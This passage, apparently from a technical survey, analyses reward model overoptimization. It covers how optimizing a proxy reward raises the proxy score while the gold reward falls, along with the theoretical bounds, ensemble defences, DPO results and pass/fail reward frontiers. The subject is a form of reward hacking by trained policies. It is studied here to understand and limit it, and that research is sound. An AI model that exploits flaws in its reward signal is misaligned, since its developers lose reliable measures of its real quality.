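| 0.25 | 6.32 | 94% | 3.87 | 0.13 | 1.97 |

At first, the policy mostly moves probability from A to C, and the gold reward doubles. Then D becomes dominant, and the gold reward drops below its starting value. The proxy's root-mean-square error under the reference policy is only 0.13, and a sample of 100 responses would not include D about 90 percent of the time. A developer could therefore test this proxy on ordinary responses and find it almost perfectly accurate.

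If the fall comes from unfamiliar responses, collecting new comparisons from the partly optimized policy should help. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model k times during a run. They assumed that α and β stay the same each time and that the distances d add up. Each stage then covers d/k, and the total gold gain is

d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With the constants used earlier, a reinforcement learning run that reaches d = 10 gains 0.79 with one reward model and 6.3 with four. The predicted benefit grows without limit as k increases because the slope at zero is infinite, so the formula must fail for large k. The researchers noted this and left the experiment to others.

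### Does theory predict the fall?

Mroueh set out to explain the fall with an inequality for the exponentially tilted policy. In the notation used for the frontier, where ψ is the log moment generating function of a centred reward, it is

gold gain ≤ proxy gain − λ · ( ψ_proxy(1/λ) − ψ_gold(1/λ) )

The subtracted term measures how much more the proxy rewards tilting than the gold reward does. Mroueh then assumes that this term is at least δ·K_gold for some positive δ. Here K_gold is the divergence of the policy that would be optimal for the gold reward at the same λ. If the proxy is sub-Gaussian, this gives

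gold gain ≤ σ√(2K) − δ·K_gold

The result looks like α√K − βK, the formula for best-of-n, but mostly because it assumes that the proxy overestimates the gold reward by an amount that grows with KL. That assumption is close to what needs explaining. The two KL divergences also belong to different policies.

The assumption can even be too weak to make the ceiling on the gold gain fall. If both rewards are normal, with variance s² for the proxy and σ² for the gold reward, then for a fixed δ the assumption holds only while 1/λ is below (s² − σ²)/(δσ²). The ceiling doesn't start to fall until 1/λ reaches the larger value s²/(δσ²). In the example with response D, the original inequality is valid at every λ, but its ceiling rises from 0.68 at λ = 1 to 2.48 at λ = 0.25, while the actual gain falls from 0.62 to −0.57.

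For best-of-n, Mroueh assumes that the proxy is never wrong by more than ε and adds an error term of at most 2ε to the ceiling. The resulting bound doesn't show the gold reward falling either. A proxy with such a small error everywhere can't fail badly, because the gold gain always stays within 2ε of the proxy gain.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the inequality with an exact expression. Let w be the factor by which tilting multiplies a response's probability. The gold reward lost by optimizing the proxy instead of the gold reward, at the same λ, is

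loss = Cov_π_ref( gold reward, w_gold − w_proxy )

At λ = 0.33 in the example, the loss is 1.92 − 0.67 = 1.25. The ratio w_proxy/w_gold is proportional to e^(error/λ), so a smaller λ magnifies the proxy's errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the proxy's impact grows exponentially as the penalty shrinks, and that this explains Gao and colleagues' curves.

The expression is correct, but it doesn't imply that the loss always grows. If the error is independent of the gold reward, the loss is zero at every λ for which both tilted policies exist, but reaching the same gold reward with the proxy requires more KL. With σ = τ = 1 and λ = 0.5, tilting by either reward raises the gold reward by 2, but the KL is 2 nats with the gold reward and 4 with the proxy. This difference is visible in a plot of reward against KL but not in a comparison at equal λ. In the example with response D, the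 loss does grow, but it can't exceed 2, the range of the gold reward.

They also prove that the loss is at most a constant times the product of the gold reward's standard deviation and the proxy's root-mean-square error under the reference policy. If rewards lie between −B and B, the constant can be as large as e^(2B/λ)/λ. In the example with λ = 1, the bound is 5.4 and the actual loss is 0.03.

### What averaging reward models can fix

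A common defence against overoptimization is to train several reward models and optimize their average. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as the number of models m grows, the gold reward of the tilted policy approaches the value achieved by optimizing the gold reward directly, at a rate of 1/√m. They assume that rewards are bounded and the models are drawn independently, so the root-mean-square error of the average shrinks as 1/√m, and the bound on the lost gold reward shrinks at the same rate.

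The result also requires the models to be unbiased, meaning that for every response their average score approaches the gold reward as more models are added. Errors that all the models share don't average out. If each model has an independent error of 0.3 and a shared error of 0.1, the combined error falls from 0.32 for one model to 0.14 for ten, but no number of models can bring it below 0.1.

In the example, averaging would work well if only one model in ten overrated D by 4 and the others scored it correctly. D's average score would still be biased, but at about 0.4 it would be too low to shift the policy away from B and C. If every model overrated D by 4, averaging would not reduce the error. Models trained on the same comparisons, starting from the same language model, may well share such errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work, and their experiments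 test neither the ensembling theorem nor the expression for the loss.

They also describe one way in which every reward model could share an error. Suppose annotators compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding M to the score of every helpful answer and subtracting M from the score of every refusal doesn't change the score difference within any compared pair, so the training loss stays the same. But it multiplies the tilted policy's odds of giving a helpful answer rather than a refusal by e^(2M/λ), which is about 55 for M = 1 and λ = 0.5. Comparing helpful answers with refusals would remove this ambiguity.

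Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude more broadly that Bradley–Terry training captures only which response is better, not by how much. This fits experiments in which the response with the higher gold score always wins, but it goes too far when labels are noisy, because the share of annotators who prefer a response then indicates the size of the difference.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n limits the damage by choosing less strictly among the candidates. Aminian and colleagues bound its regret, the difference between the highest possible true reward and the one it achieves. For ordinary best-of-n, with rewards between 0 and R, their bound is

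regret ≤ E · ( 1/√p_proxy + 1/√p_gold ) + 2R · √( ½ · ln(1 + (1/p_proxy − 1)/N) )

E is the proxy's largest error on any response. The two probabilities are what the reference policy assigns to the responses with the highest proxy reward and to those with the highest gold reward. The soft version replaces E with a milder average of the error and adds a term proportional to λ. A larger λ reduces the effect of the proxy's worst errors but also weakens the optimization, so an intermediate λ gives the best guarantee.

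The bound is often too loose to be useful. In the example with response D, E is 4, p_proxy is 0.001 and p_gold is 0.2. As N grows, the bound approaches 135, although the regret can't exceed 2. The bound also always improves as N grows, so it can't explain why too many candidates would make the answer worse.

Aminian and colleagues sampled answers from a model with 1 billion parameters, selected among them with either a strong or a weak reward model, and used another language model to judge their true quality. With the weak reward model, quality declined at large N, and softer selection reduced the decline. The experiment supports the practical advice, but it doesn't test the formula.

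### How much gain can preference data support?

Aouad and colleagues model what can be learned from M preference comparisons and use the model to derive the ceiling mentioned earlier, which stops rising once K passes roughly ln M. They also show that some policies achieve gains of the same order, √(min{ln M, K}).

In their model, each of a large number of possible responses has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is admissible for a given prompt with probability p. The data set consists of M labeled pairs of responses, and the pairs are chosen independently of the rewards and the prompt. The reference policy picks an admissible response independently of the rewards. The aligned policy may use the labels in any way, so the upper bound applies to every method of training a reward model.

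The first half of the proof uses the Donsker–Varadhan argument from the section on upper bounds to bound the gain in terms of K. Under the reference policy, the reward of the chosen response is normally distributed, so the gain is at most σ√(2K).

The second half limits the gain by M. The M pairs contain at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than picking the best admissible response that appears in the data. Let Z be how far that response's reward lies above the mean, or zero if no such response is above the mean. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are admissible, so for any t > 0

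E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · e^(σ²t²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(σ²t²/2)

By Jensen's inequality, e^(t·E[Z]) is no larger than the left-hand side. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ E[Z] ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + σ²t/2

The lowest value over t is σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Combining the two halves,

gain ≤ σ√( 2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)} )

For example, with 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the data limit is 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.7σ. The second half of the proof doesn't involve K, so increasing K beyond 8.7 nats can't raise the ceiling in this example.

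To show that a policy can achieve gains of this order, Aouad and colleagues use all the comparisons on a small set of about √(2M) responses and compare every pair in it. This reveals the complete ranking of the set. The reference policy chooses uniformly among its admissible members. The aligned policy draws a random subset of up to e^K admissible members and returns the highest-ranked one. Picking one of s equally likely responses costs at most ln s nats, so the policy stays within K. When e^K and the number of admissible members are both large, the gain is close to

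σ√( 2 · min{K, ln(p√(2M))} )

Aouad and colleagues describe the two results as within a factor of √2 of each other. The ratio approaches √2 as M grows if p is fixed and data are the limiting factor, because ln √M is half of ln M. The gap can be wider at realistic sizes. With M = 300,000 and p = 0.01, about eight members of the ranked set are admissible, and the best of eight normal rewards is about 1.4σ above the mean, a third of the 4.2σ ceiling.

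With noisy labels, the policy ranks responses by how often they win their comparisons. The loss from ranking errors vanishes as the set of responses grows, but the proof gives little indication of how quickly. When the noise scale equals σ, the bound on the loss doesn't fall below σ until the set has about 10³⁵ responses, though the real loss may be far smaller.

The proxy in this construction is also unusual in that it scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. The average proxy reward therefore equals the average gold reward under any policy, so allowing more drift can't lower the gold reward, and the model predicts a plateau. The gold reward can fall only if a proxy scores some responses higher than the data justify, as happens with D.

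### Testing the data limit

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M by fitting a + b·f(M), with four choices of f, to the peak gold gains from the experiment described earlier. They did this for both best-of-n and an approximation of the tilted policy. The table gives the share of variance each f explained in some of the settings.

| Proxy, labels and method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
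|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, noiseless, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, noiseless, tilted policy | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gain clearly grows far more slowly than M or √M, but the evidence that it grows as √(ln M) rather than ln M is much weaker. For the smallest proxy, the difference between these two fits was never statistically significant, and with noisy labels ln M fitted slightly better. Aouad and colleagues suggest that more data may be needed for the predicted pattern to emerge with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

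The fitted curve also differs slightly from the theoretical one. In the theory, p is inside the square root and the gain has no separate constant, while the fit adds a free constant a outside the root.

A larger problem is that the experiment doesn't match the theorem's model. Each training response appeared in only one comparison. If rewards were independent, as the model assumes, every winner would have the same expected reward, 0.56σ above the mean, and more data couldn't raise the gain beyond that. The test responses answered new prompts and appeared in no comparison, so the theorem's model would predict no gain on them. Real reward models do produce gains, because they learn features that carry over to new responses. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge this in part by calling p a stylized measure of how well preferences generalize across prompts. The fits therefore support slow, roughly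 logarithmic growth as an empirical regularity, but they don't confirm the mechanism in the proof. A proxy whose correlation with the gold reward gradually improved might produce a similar curve.

The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The results therefore don't show whether more comparisons on the same prompts would have helped as much.

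Treating gold scores as normally distributed is another approximation. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores of 8,192 responses for each of four test prompts. All four distributions had a longer lower tail, with skewness between −0.22 and −0.75. Under the skewness correction derived earlier, this would reduce the best possible gain at 2 nats from 2σ to between 1.85σ and 1.5σ. The frontier for the gold reward would therefore fall below the square-root curve even if the proxy were perfect.

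The theory also implies that the useful amount of drift grows with ln M. For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so the number of candidates worth drawing should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues recommend scaling the KL limit with ln M, but they report no test of whether the peaks shift to higher KL at that rate.

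## Does the pattern hold for newer algorithms and for pass/fail rewards?

Algorithms that train directly on preferences give curves much like those of 2022. Their win rates fit better against √K than against K, but several formulas fit about equally well. But with pass/fail rewards, the best achievable gain grows at first as the square root of the KL divergence and then stops growing, at 2.3 nats if the reference policy passes 10 percent of the time.

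### Training directly on preferences

For each pair of a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, DPO and its relatives compute a margin

m = λ · [ ln( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − ln( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) ]

DPO minimizes ln(1 + e^−m), identity preference optimization (IPO) minimizes (m − 1)², and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) minimizes the larger of 0 and 1 − m.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of TL;DR summaries. They used all three losses, each at seven values of λ. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the data set, and the models' win rate served as the gold reward.

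With all three losses, the win rate first rose with K and then fell. When λ was small, runs often did best after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model drifted furthest and declined almost at once, while the largest model showed little or no decline under IPO. One likely reason is that IPO penalizes margins above 1, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The curves were similar for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data.

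They then fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β ln d) with d = √K. Its root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in K. But a quadratic in d, which contains the same two terms as the best-of-n formula, α√K − βK, did about as well. The fits support √K as the horizontal variable but don't show which formula is right. Small differences in shape would be hard to detect, because each curve of fully trained models has only seven points, and a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 256 comparisons.

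These experiments can't test the square-root pattern for the optimized reward itself. A DPO model's implicit reward is λ ln(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt, so every checkpoint defines its own reward and is exactly the tilted policy for that reward. The gain in implicit reward is λ · [K + KL(π_ref‖π)] by definition, whatever the model has learned.

DPO's loss also leaves much of the policy's drift from the reference undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one marking the first response as better than the second and one marking the reverse. The loss then depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the first two responses. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, the reference already minimizes the loss. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first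 two responses also minimizes it, with a KL divergence of 0.41 nats from the reference. So does a policy that puts nearly all its probability on the third and splits the rest evenly, with a divergence of almost 1.10 nats.

### Why a win rate levels off

A win rate can't exceed 100 percent, so its gain can't keep growing as √K. If a model's win rate starts at 40 percent and reaches 60 percent at 1 nat, the square-root pattern predicts 100 percent at 9 nats and an impossible 120 percent at 16.

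The win-rate curve must flatten well before it reaches the limit. Suppose the gold reward is normal with standard deviation σ, the policy is the best possible at its KL divergence K, and the judge always picks the response with the higher gold reward. The aligned policy's mean gold reward is then σ√(2K) above the reference policy's. The difference in gold reward between one response from each policy has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the aligned policy wins with probability Φ(√K), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

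| K (nats) | Gain in gold reward | Win rate against the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.71σ | 69% |
| 1 | 1.41σ | 84% |
| 4 | 2.83σ | 97.7% |
| 9 | 4.24σ | 99.9% |

A gold reward that follows the square root exactly would therefore look saturated by about 4 nats if researchers reported only win rates, so a plateau in the win rate is not evidence against the pattern in the underlying reward. Saturation does not explain the declines in the direct alignment experiments, because Φ(√K) never falls as K increases.

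### Replications with open models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the OpenAI design with public models. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold scores. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, and PPO for 3,000 steps.

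Their gold curves changed with proxy size and the amount of data in similar ways to Gao and colleagues'. For best-of-n, the fall in gold reward was hard to see until they flipped 25 percent of the training labels. They plotted their results on a √K axis but fitted no formula, so they reproduced the shape of the curves without testing the equations.

Their PPO plots would be a poor test of the square root anyway. To avoid negative estimates of K, they averaged half the squared log ratio, ½[ln(π/π_ref)]². If they used the log ratio of the whole response, this average is at least K²/2, so it overstates the divergence once K exceeds 2 nats. For the best policy under a normally distributed reward, it equals K + K²/2, so 16 nats would be measured as 144. A gain proportional to √K would then bend downwards on their axis. The error is much smaller if they applied the formula to each token and summed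 the results, but their definition doesn't specify which they did.

The experiments also show that the amount of drift alone doesn't determine the peak. With noisy labels, PPO against a single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2 to avoid a decline, and that penalty noticeably reduced the final gold reward. With an ensemble of five proxies that either used the lowest score or subtracted a term for disagreement, a penalty of 0.01 was enough.

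Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, criticized reading a reward–KL curve from the checkpoints of one run, because longer training could find a policy with the same KL divergence as a checkpoint but a higher reward. They instead trained a separate policy to near convergence for each of several KL penalties, using the open T5-large model for summarization and the closed PaLM-2-XXS model for dialogue.

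With this design, the square-root pattern can be tested without fitting a curve. At the best policy, the slope of the reward–KL frontier equals λ, so if the frontier is a√K, that policy has K = a²/(4λ²). Halving λ should then quadruple the KL divergence and double the reward gain. If it doesn't, either the frontier isn't a square root or training has not reached it.

Eisenstein and colleagues also trained 25 reward models for each task and size, using five pretraining runs. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary data but scored optimized responses differently, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. A gold model that shares its pretraining with the proxy may therefore share its errors and show too small a decline. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect this affected Bai and colleagues' comparison of two reward models.

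A further replication, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), used OPT models, with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Under PPO, the gold reward again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. This rise and fall has now appeared in several model families, but evidence for a specific equation is still limited.

### The frontier for a pass/fail reward

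Many newer training runs use rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose that the reference policy passes a prompt with probability p and the aligned policy with probability q. By the data processing inequality,

K ≥ q · ln(q/p) + (1−q) · ln((1−q)/(1−p))

The two sides are equal if the aligned policy preserves the relative probabilities among the passing answers and among the failing ones. The exponentially tilted policy does this because it multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. The right-hand side is therefore the smallest KL divergence at which a policy can gain G = q − p.

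*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the same formula. The frontier ends at what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with all failing answers removed. There, q = 1, K = ln(1/p) and the gain is 1 − p, which no policy can exceed even at a larger KL divergence.

The table compares the end of the frontier with the square-root approximation for small changes, √(2·Var·K), where Var = p(1−p) is the variance of the reward.

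| Pass rate p | KL at the end (nats) | Maximum gain | √(2·Var·K) at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

When passes are rare, the reward has a long upper tail, and the frontier rises faster than the square-root formula before it stops rising. At p = 0.1, the best policy gains 0.40 at 0.51 nats, while the formula gives 0.30. If the reference policy passes more than about 28 percent of the time, the formula overestimates the maximum gain.

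A set of prompts with different pass rates can nevertheless produce a nearly straight line. Suppose that half the problems have a pass rate of 50 percent and half have a pass rate of 1 percent, and that one λ applies to all of them:

| λ | Average K (nats) | Average gain | Gain divided by √K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 1.37 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
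| Approaching 0 | 2.65 | 0.745 | 0.46 |

On the hard problems alone, the gain divided by √K more than triples between the start and end of the frontier. For average accuracy, this ratio falls by only about 10 percent, from 0.51 for very small changes to 0.46. A roughly straight plot of average accuracy against √K would therefore be weak evidence that individual problems follow the pattern. Beyond 2.65 nats, average accuracy can't rise any further.

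### Drift without further gain

On the pass/fail frontier, the odds of passing are e^(1/λ) times the reference policy's odds. To reach a 90 percent pass rate, the penalty λ must be 0.23 if the reference policy's pass rate p is 10 percent, but 0.45 if p is 50 percent. Dymetman therefore recommends choosing a target pass rate and calculating λ from it, which requires an estimate of p.

Penalties used in practice are often far smaller. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.001 for verifiable tasks. At p = 0.1, the best policy under that penalty fails with odds of 9e^−1000, so it practically always passes, but its KL divergence is only 2.30 nats. With a normally distributed reward, by contrast, dividing λ by 10 multiplies the best policy's KL divergence by 100.

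Removing the KL penalty, as *DAPO* does, leaves the maximum pass rate unchanged, but the objective no longer favours the filtered model because every policy that always passes has the same objective value. For example, a policy that always returns one particular correct answer with reference probability e^−50 has a KL divergence of 50 nats, but its reward gain is the same as that of the filtered model, which has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats.

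Dymetman argues that even a small positive penalty can push a real model towards such concentrated policies. A language model can easily learn to repeat one passing answer, but it may be unable to reproduce the filtered model's whole distribution. He illustrates this with three-token sequences that pass if the first and last tokens match. About 35 percent of the reference policy's sequences pass, and each token the trained model generates can depend only on the previous one.

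At λ = 0.2, the trained model put 97 percent of its probability on three of the nine passing sequences. At λ = 0.1, it put 97 percent on a single sequence. Always returning that sequence requires a KL divergence of at least 1.7 nats, compared with only about 1.05 for the filtered model. In real reasoning training, such concentration could explain why single attempts become more accurate while the chance of solving a problem in many attempts sometimes falls. The toy example shows that this mechanism is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

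Measured reward–KL curves for reasoning training seem to be scarce, and none is well known for a current frontier model, although some may exist. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) calls the effect of the KL term in this kind of training "largely under-examined". Researchers who train without a KL penalty don't need K to run the algorithm, which may be one reason they have turned to other predictors.

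### Entropy as a predictor

A policy's entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability over the available choices. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) covers eleven open models from four families, trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 percent and the models had made 76 percent of their eventual performance gain.

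Cui and colleagues, who ran these experiments, summarize the relation between performance R and entropy H with the formula

R = −a·e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the set-up. As entropy approaches zero, the predicted performance approaches b − a. The formula therefore has a ceiling, unlike a√K, and a developer could estimate that ceiling before training ends.

The two formulas can both hold at the start of training. For a small change to the policy, entropy and reward usually both change in proportion to the size of the step, so reward can be roughly linear in entropy and also proportional to √K.

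But entropy can't determine reward in general. A policy that always gives the same answer has zero entropy, but its reward depends on whether that answer is correct. Cui and colleagues found their relation in runs without measures to control entropy, and such measures can change the relation. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that clipping updates in PPO and GRPO affects entropy even when rewards are random. Clipping raises entropy when applied to below-average responses and lowers it when applied to above-average ones, so a developer can change entropy without giving the model anything useful to learn.

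*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the methods' accuracy rankings didn't follow their entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the larger model solved 71.0 percent of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics test, compared with the best result of 77.2 percent at that size. Entropy may predict accuracy within one training recipe, but these results make it unreliable for comparing recipes.

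### Compute as a predictor

Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), relate the pass rate to the computing power C spent on reinforcement learning:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the initial pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how sharply the curve rises. Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. They found that this curve gave more stable fits than a power law. Their fits generally leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, so they provide little evidence about the start of training, where the small-change argument for √K is strongest. The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

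The curve resembles the pass/fail frontier. On that frontier, the pass rate for one prompt is

q = 1 / ( 1 + ((1−p)/p) · e^(−1/λ) )

If a policy moved along the frontier while 1/λ grew in proportion to ln C, its pass rate would follow Khatri and colleagues' formula with R₀ = 0 and A = 1. The similarity doesn't establish a common cause, because actual training may stay far from the frontier.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this formula with a simpler one in which the pass rate rises linearly with ln C. Both formulas explained more than 99 percent of the variance on average over the fitted range. Extrapolating to twice the compute was reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. The plateau that distinguishes the two formulas typically appears only late in training, beyond most compute budgets.

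The logarithmic fit also limits how far the 2022 observations carry over. If K still grew with the square of the number of steps, as in Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, and the gain followed √K, doubling the number of steps would double the gain. Under the logarithmic formula, each doubling of compute adds only a constant amount. If compute is proportional to the number of steps, then over the range where the formula fits, either K grows more slowly than it did in 2022 or the gain no longer follows √K. To tell which, researchers would have to record K as well as reward and compute.
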